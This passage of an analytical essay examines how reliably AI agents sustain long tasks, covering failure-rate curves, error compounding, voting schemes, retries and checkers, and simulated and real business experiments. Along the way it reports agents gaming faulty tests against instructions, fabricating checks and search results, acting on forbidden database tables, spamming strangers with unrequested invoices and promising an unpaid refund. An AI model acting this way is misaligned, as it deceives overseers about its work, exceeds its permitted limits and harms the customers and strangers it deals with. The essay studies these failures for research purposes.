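In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more general curve, which can be written as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

The failure rate stays constant over a task when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every agent, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

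Applying a value of 0.6 to the same agent and task changes the results considerably:

| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task in one run | 5% | 19% |
| One eight-hour piece | 87% | 77% |
| All 21 pieces without a checker | 5% | 0.4% |
| All 21 pieces with a perfect checker and up to three attempts | 96% | 77% |

If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting the task without checking the pieces makes failure more likely, because each piece begins with the riskiest period. A good checker still prevents many times more failures than the splitting adds.

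But the curve doesn't show that the failure rate falls within any single task. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Agents fail the harder ones at short lengths, so successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier ones. The average failure rate then seems to fall with length even if the rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a METR-style curve with a slope *β* below 1, such as the 0.86 calculated earlier, is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks.

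Zhao also tested whether steps become harder when they belong to a longer task. Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying each by one given number and adding another to get the next. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step and a 48-step version, and the model attempted each version eight times. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect with chains of 48 and 96 steps.

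Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task. The error rate fell back to about the level of the short version. Splitting the task itself lowered the error rate, contrary to the constant-rate model, but it required a correct intermediate value, which in practice someone or something has to verify. Both models were small and the task was arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents writing software.

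### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes can also raise its failure rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

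If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times as long. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, which it did not in practice. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

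To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Very large models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but they made more mistakes as the number of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones. Language models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, so a record full of errors may make another error more likely.

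Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, though ordinary models told to write out their steps still did. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176.

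Sinha and colleagues also tested several remedies. Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their steps, did better at first when told to recheck the total, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked much better, because it removed old errors from view. This was easy to do in their task because the running total was all the model needed from earlier turns. Starting a fresh session also removes old errors from an agent's view, provided its notes don't carry them over.

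Real tasks have many possible actions, and agents can often undo a mistake, which the experiment's scoring didn't allow. The researchers also reviewed other people's notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern. These shares are rough because correctness is harder to judge in such runs.

### A million moves without an error

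In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all of these moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

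MAKER gave each agent a single move. The agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several agents answered each question, and the system accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with a lead of *k* votes with probability

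$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, a single agent per move would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If an answer needed a two-vote lead to be accepted, the system would solve the puzzle without a mistake about 35% of the time. With a three-vote lead, it would do so about 99.9% of the time.

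Voting works only if agents don't tend to make the same mistake. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Around one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, presumably because the model's reasoning had become confused.

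The puzzle took more than a million moves, each dependent on the one before, yet no agent needed to keep track of more than one move. A long chain of dependent steps therefore does not always require one agent to stay coherent throughout.

But the puzzle is an unusually favourable case. Every agent received a strategy that was known to work, and a short list of disk positions contained all the relevant history. Each step had one right answer, so the system could tally votes by counting exact matches. Two good programmers given the same eight-hour piece of software would almost never write identical code. Even in the puzzle, giving each agent more steps would make matching answers rarer, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent. A month-long software project therefore needs tests or reviewers that can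 accept different good solutions.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their main result covers only carrying one out. In early experiments, they also let agents vote on how to divide large multiplication problems, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into steps this small.

### Deeper tasks and broader tasks

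A task can become longer because it has more dependent steps or because it contains more separate jobs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in both ways. Deepening a task inserts necessary steps between existing ones, such as checking permissions before changing a file. Broadening combines several independent tasks into one, such as stacking cubes and then lining up a sphere. The paper describes deepening as better suited to operating systems and databases, and broadening as better suited to websites and simulated robots.

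The study covered more than 3,100 runs by variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success stayed fairly stable or declined gradually when tasks were lengthened slightly, then dropped sharply as they grew longer. A constant failure rate would produce the largest drop at the start, so this pattern suggests that the failure rate rose as tasks grew. The sharp drop came after very small extensions in tasks with websites and simulated robots, but later in tasks with operating systems and databases. Because tasks were lengthened differently in these areas, the results don't show whether depth or breadth causes more trouble.

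The distinction between broad and deep tasks still affects what a harness can do. A harness can give each part of a broad task to a fresh session, and mainly has to check that the parts haven't disturbed each other, for example that stacking the cubes didn't knock something over. A deep task is closer to what METR counts as a single long task. Each step builds on the last, so an error has to be caught before later work relies on it.

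Planning mistakes, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a large share of the failures. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch the payments tables in a database. During a later clean-up, the agent proposed deleting an index from those tables, although the instruction was still in its context window. A checker that compared each action with the original instructions could have caught the mistake without following the rest of the work.

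### Where errors enter and which checks would reach them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which described the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", also traced where errors began. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. For each run, Claude identified the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure, any evidence against it, and the checks that could have caught it.

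The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, it made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried to correct course in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. Often an agent noticed that the team was repeating itself and changed the next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition.

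| Check | Share of runs in which it could have reached the error |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence that the agent ignored | 74% |
| The harness fixes the task's goal and limits at the start | 67% |
| The agent compares its beliefs with the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule stops runs that are no longer making progress | 40% |
| The harness records the source of every stored fact | 38% |
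| Tests | 21% |

Tests probably rank low because most of the tasks involved finding information. Tests caught far more in the C compiler project, where agents could compare their results with those of an established compiler.

Restoring an agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In ten runs, for example, a manager agent had passed on a garbled or altered version of the task. A checker that received the same version could approve work that matched it but not the original task. The 21-piece example assumes a correct plan, so its 96% is an upper limit for projects in which the plan may be wrong.

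Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the checks in place, so the shares in the table are Claude's judgments about what could have worked. No human annotators repeated the analysis, though Claude's starting points were within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had both. Many of the runs were only 10 to 30 steps long, far fewer than a month-long project would take.

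### When agents learn to satisfy the checker

Letting agents retry until a checker accepts their work can select for the wrong work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

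A harness that kept starting new agents until the code passed every test would reject every honest solution here and accept the first one that cheated. If 7% of attempts cheat, this would take about 14 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts would make it almost certain that the harness accepts a solution that cheats.

Vaid then placed agents in teams of four and 16. Each team shared a file listing its members' submissions from the previous round and whether each had been accepted. The file was empty in the first round, so agents had nobody to copy, but 33% still cheated. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence in the teams' prompt, a promise to accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A single line in a shared prompt can therefore cause many agents to fail in the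 same way.

Retries would be much less useful if ordinary errors had shared causes like this. In the 21-piece example with a constant failure rate, the chance that all three attempts at a piece fail is about 0.2%. If each further attempt after a first failure had a 50% chance of failing, that figure would rise to about 3%, and the project would have only a 50% chance of success even with a perfect checker. Vaid measured cheating, though, and honest mistakes may be less closely linked across attempts. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between attempts to avoid repeating errors that a particular prompt triggers.

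## Work that depends on accumulated understanding or elapsed time

Handoffs and retries work best when notes can hold everything the next session needs and a test can quickly tell good work from bad. Building a C compiler comes close to meeting both conditions, but much other work doesn't. A person who has spent three weeks on a problem has an understanding of it that may not fit into notes. Some results are hard to judge or take weeks to appear, and some work has to wait for customers to reply. In these cases, month-long work may need something that lasts a month, though not necessarily a single session.

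### What a worker knows by the fourth week

People who know a project well work much faster than newcomers, as METR found with its own code. Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that language models lack this kind of learning on the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for the podcast's post-production, and found it hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models. An employee improves over months by absorbing corrections, but a model starts each session without the corrections it received in earlier ones.

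TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) summarises Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone. A child who has never played tries a piece and fails. The teacher writes down what went wrong, sends the child away and gives the notes to another child who has never played. The teacher can repeat this with any number of children, but none becomes a musician.

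The comparison applies to skills that people can't put into words. It applies less well to much of what a newcomer learns in the first weeks of a software project, such as where things are, which approaches failed and what the customer wants, because an agent can write all of that down.

Patel did see models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had corrected several paragraphs, but the model lost this grasp of his taste when the session ended. This supports longer sessions, but only up to the size of the context window. A model that writes 100 tokens per second fills a million-token window in under three hours and would fill about 260 of them in 30 days. The harness would have to compact each one, so the agent would be relying on notes again.

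How much an agent is held back by not accumulating experience depends on whether that experience only saves time or is necessary for the work. Suppose a person completes ten units of work in a four-week project: one in the first week, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. A worker who stayed at the first week's level would need ten weeks, or 400 working hours. An agent at that level but three times as fast would finish in 133 hours, about five and a half days of continuous work. But if the last four units require an understanding that nobody has in the first week, the agent will never finish them, however long it runs.

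### Whether notes or retraining can supply the learning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. In his experience, once the technology is good enough and he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem stays solved. The person who sets up the system does the learning and records it in the instructions. This is a good answer for recurring work, like editing a weekly podcast, but a weaker one for a one-off, month-long project, because nobody has had the chance to work out the instructions beforehand.

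By September 2026, Patel's team had handed part of its production work to an agent. The page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes xAI's Grok Bot opening the transcript whenever an editor posts a rough cut and matching Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. The description is part of an advertisement for Grok Bot, and matching notes to a transcript requires little of the taste that Patel found models couldn't acquire.

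*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a less favourable result from Ou and Burnham at the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down what they had learned for later attempts. After 30 attempts, they still hadn't improved. The experiment resembles Patel's line of children with a saxophone, with the models writing the notes themselves. Notes worked much better in Salesforce's ten-day project, where later sessions mainly needed to know the goal, the plan and the state of the experiments.

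Developers can also put experience into the model itself by training it further. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* summarises the September discussion, in which Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, told Patel how Cursor updates its coding model Composer. Every five hours, Cursor tests the latest version on an internal benchmark, releases it if it has improved and discards it otherwise.

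O'Neill said that the method works poorly when a developer keeps making small updates for one company or task. After several hundred updates that train the model to imitate good answers, it starts to lose general abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, changes the model much less, so the model forgets less but also gains little new knowledge. A month-long project is this kind of narrow case because the model has only that project's sessions to learn from.

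Researchers disagree about how hard forgetting will be to overcome. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra told Patel that a model's gains level off if developers train it indefinitely, which is why they eventually start again with a new base model. All three guests expected the time between new versions to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in being right because he cofounded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that learn continuously.

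An agent that learns on the job therefore needs lasting memory, either in files or in the model's weights. It needs a long session only when what it has learned can't be stored in either, and that works only while the understanding fits in one context window.

### Evaluations that METR's staff would not use

Retries help only if a checker catches most bad attempts, and for some work no such checker exists. When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, they included tasks that depend on judgment and that a program can't score.

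One task asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. METR still rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably somewhat lower than the standard for a design METR would use.

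In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for testing Opus 5.5 before its release.

Faisal notes that there are few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so it's hard to predict how fast models will improve. The poor scores don't look like a failure of long coherence, because a person can read and score an argument in one sitting, and a model that does this badly hasn't lost track of weeks of work. More hours in the same session probably wouldn't help.

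METR (2026) had seen a similar gap in June. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

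When models have weak judgment, the agent on a long project chooses worse directions, and a second model that checks its work may fail to detect this. A person can sometimes make up for both problems with a few well-placed decisions, as Carlini did for the C compiler.

### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to carry out entire research projects, including choosing what to test. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

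The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for using the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers initially gave each agent five days, then extended this to six.

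| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an original author, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| When the agent narrowed its search | After five hours, having planned 42 | After rejecting six approaches in 14 hours |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Times a software fault reset the session | 5 | 14 |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

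The agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up quickly when they failed. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". That agent had more than 100 hours left when it rejected its last approach, and it spent them refining the paper about the negative result.

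Throughout the work, each agent could send its draft to a separate reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a subagent with an empty context to try something new, but they rarely did.

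Retries couldn't fix these projects because every attempt revised the same weak approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and a harness that relied on it alone would have stopped there with a bad paper. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

Memory loss explains some of the failures. The agents ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier, such as the page limit and the minimum time for exploring ideas, and Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction. But one agent's session was reset almost three times as often as the other's, and the researchers saw no matching difference in the quality of their papers. They also suspect that neither agent would have reached a positive result with several more weeks.

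The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset in which the change was real instead of artificial, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample, and the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, with far more computing power, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and stronger models have appeared since.

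Still, the agents failed even though they had time and money left and had received fair criticism. Research like this requires better judgment about when to abandon an approach and what would count as a convincing result, which neither a longer session nor better notes would provide.

### Simulated months and real days

Some work takes a month because it depends on outside events that take that long. A trial has a fixed length, a crop needs a season to grow, and the other side in a negotiation needs time to consider an offer. Researchers can test part of this in a simulation, where days pass as fast as the agent acts.

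In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine. It emails suppliers, waits for deliveries, restocks the machine and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average over five runs, though it sold nothing in its worst run. The one person who tried finished with $844.

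In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived. When this failed, it concluded that the business was finished and tried to close it, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee continued, the agent reported it to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the moment the context window filled up, so running out of memory did not seem to be the cause.

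Later models were much steadier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. It also promised a customer a refund and never paid it. Agents can therefore manage a simple business over a long period in simulation, where suppliers and customers answer on schedule and nobody blocks the agent's email account.

Real businesses have been harder. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours to expand an iPhone app with 61 users. Anti-bot defences kept it from posting on several platforms, and its attempts to buy advertising failed. It asked the founder of a patients' group for permission to promote the app, and he replied within a few hours. The computer then ran out of memory and froze for three hours. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

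In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times. It first cut the price to $4.99 a year, lowered it again a few hours later, and made the app free just before the deadline. The app had so few users that no price lasted long enough to show whether it worked.

Slow feedback limits the number of attempts however fast the agent is. If a new price needs a week of sales to evaluate, a month allows four attempts, one after another. That is usually enough for an agent whose choices succeed half the time, but one whose choices succeed 10% of the time has only a 34% chance of finding a good price. If each test took a minute, the weaker agent could make up for its poor judgment with many retries.

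### How seven agents spent 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a longer experiment with seven models. Each agent received $300, its own computer, an email address and a way to take payments, and was told to make as much money as it could. The runs were planned to last 72 hours.

None of the agents found a paying customer. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code, and when email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices for work they hadn't ordered. Grok emailed job seekers so often that one complained in a public forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

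Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the planned run. The seven agents wrote 7.2 million tokens, about a million each. At 100 tokens per second, that would take each agent less than three hours.

Each model ran only one business, two of the runs ended early, and no people attempted the same task for comparison. Many new businesses run by people would also earn nothing in three days. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of which model is best or what any of them could earn in a month, but it shows that an agent may spend little of a 72-hour run working.

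Sleeping can be sensible when an agent has nothing to do until somebody replies, but sleeping for forty hours is risky if nothing can wake it. A customer who wrote in the first hour would have waited until late the next day for an answer. A harness that woke the agent whenever a message arrived would avoid this delay and still let the agent sleep between messages.

### A month-long duty with five hours of running time

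An agent can be responsible for a task for a month without running for a month. Suppose a company asks an agent to negotiate with a supplier. A timer starts a session every morning. The agent reads its notes and any new messages, replies if necessary, updates the notes and stops. If each session takes ten minutes, the agent runs for five hours in 30 days, less than 1% of the time.

A person doing the same job might spend half an hour on it each working day, or about ten and a half hours over the month. In METR's terms, it would be at most a ten-and-a-half-hour task, although it takes a month to finish.

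In a month-long negotiation with a supplier, the goal, the record of both sides' offers and the timer that wakes the agent must last the whole month. The agent must also keep to its position. If it told the supplier on day 3 that $10,000 was its limit, it can't offer $12,000 on day 20 without a reason. This is coherence over a month, but the agent only needs to keep a reliable record and consult it. Elapsed time requires lasting memory and a way to wake the agent, but doesn't by itself require a long session.

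How often to wake the agent depends on how much harm a delay can do. If problems arise at random times and a session starts once a day, a problem waits 12 hours on average. Hourly sessions cut the average wait to half an hour, but they add up to 720 a month, and the agent would find nothing to do in most of them. Waking the agent when a message arrives handles the urgent cases that come with a message. The agent also needs a timer for cases where the warning sign is that something didn't happen, such as when a supplier stops replying.

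Some duties, such as watching a control room, need constant attention. People already divide these into shifts, with a log and a conversation at each handover, so the work is always covered even though no one works continuously for a month.

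## What reaching a one-month horizon would and would not show

An agent could reach a one-month horizon without running for a month. An agent that reached it might still be unable to do a month of somebody's job, because METR's tasks leave out much of what a job involves.

### Rebuilding programs without seeing their code

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, a benchmark the research group developed with METR to find the largest software project an agent can complete alone. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs, including compression tools, programming language interpreters and software for biologists. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take a human engineer weeks to months.

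The agent never sees the original source code and has no internet access. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original in hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers, and counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes all of them.

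Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the benchmark's standard. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, a range that includes the 167 hours of a month-long task. By that estimate, the agent would have been between six and 49 times faster than the engineer.

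Opus 4.7 worked alone in a simple harness with compaction. It had to stay coherent for 14 hours, which is at least five times as long as the average session in the C compiler project but far less than a month.

According to results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run and passed over 99% of the tests on four more. They struggled most with ruff, a program that checks and formats Python code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

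It's less clear how large a program agents can rebuild. The passages Clark quotes describe a successful rebuild of pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the largest category. Both could be true if the pkl rebuild failed a few tests, as the gotree rebuild did, or if pkl belongs to a smaller category.

One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. If The Decoder is right, the run didn't fully succeed. It shows that an agent can keep working for almost three weeks, but the 14-hour run is better evidence of what agents can complete.

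Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows seven days of wall-clock time for each attempt. An agent could solve every program, including those that would take people months, without running for more than a week on any of them.

The models may have seen the original programs during training, since the programs' code is public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had apparently memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

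### What a complete specification adds

In MirrorCode, running the original program can settle almost any question about how the new one should behave. The developer of the online shop learned only after 115 hours that refunds and returns are separate events, but someone rebuilding an existing shop could have requested a refund on the first day and checked whether the stock count changed.

How precisely a task is specified makes a large difference to the horizon. In March 2026, Cotra saw a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software. That was about three doublings above the best horizon on METR's tasks, or 11 months of progress at the current pace. Cotra guessed that agents would pass 100 hours on METR's less precisely specified tasks by the end of the year.

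Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In January, METR reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research, partly because of models' poor visual perception. If that ratio held when software horizons reached 167 hours, horizons for this kind of computer use would be only about two to four hours. The ratio may well have changed since, but even long after their programming horizon passes a month, agents could remain unable to do a job that mixes programming with other work.

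### With a manager or without one

In METR's January clarifications, Thomas Kwa asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project while getting the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa concluded that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a person.

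METR's tasks can't settle the question because each one comes with all its instructions at the start. Nobody comments on a draft, changes the goal or answers questions. Two agents could have the same horizon even if one would use a manager's comments to improve its plan and the other would ignore them.

How much feedback helps depends on the manager. Suppose an agent with the constant failure rate from Ord's model does a 167-hour project in four weekly pieces. The manager reviews each week's work, notices every mistake and lets the agent redo each failed week once. An agent with a 57-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing the project. Without the manager, its chance would be 13%, and it would need a 167-hour horizon to reach 50%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the weekly reviews would be equivalent to more than five months of growth in the horizon.

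Real managers miss mistakes, but they also do things that this calculation leaves out, such as dropping a goal that no longer makes sense. Most people would struggle to do a three-year project with no feedback, so under the stricter reading, an agent would have to do more than employers expect of people.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to detect. With the slope used earlier, an agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would reach 98% only on tasks of up to about 1.8 hours. That figure is very rough, because METR's curve has only two parameters and may fit poorly at the extremes. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

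Doubling the horizon does not halve the work left for people. METR expects that even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated, so each will take a person longer to fix.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Data on real jobs are starting to appear. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results by the time each task would take a person:

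| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention in March | Completed without intervention in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

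OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes an earlier round in which an AI agent classified the outcome of each task and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed many open-ended tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

According to the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. The success rate would therefore have fallen by more than half if success had required agents to work alone. Fortune (2026) misreported these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but the hours were estimates of how long the tasks would take a human.

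OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without intervention, however, its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Kwa's question was about this difference between what agents can do with human direction and without it.

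Anthropic counts supervised work too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

### Better agents or better choices about what to delegate

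The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's researchers changed what they gave agents between March and October. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which could have raised the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

The effect could be large. Suppose researchers first delegated only code for running and serving models, where agents succeed 25% of the time, and later delegated a mix of 61% such code and 39% monitoring. The success rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real mix is much broader and nobody has claimed that it shifted this far, but the rise in this example is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks.

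Progress can also be hidden by changes in the tasks people choose, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks, which lowers its success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's separate figures for each task length correct for users submitting longer tasks, but not for tasks of the same length that are harder in other ways.

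A better test would give a fixed sample of the March tasks to the October agents. METR's task suite does roughly this, but it leaves out most of the context that makes OpenAI's tasks realistic.

### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates based on METR's trend. To extend that trend to recent models, he used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

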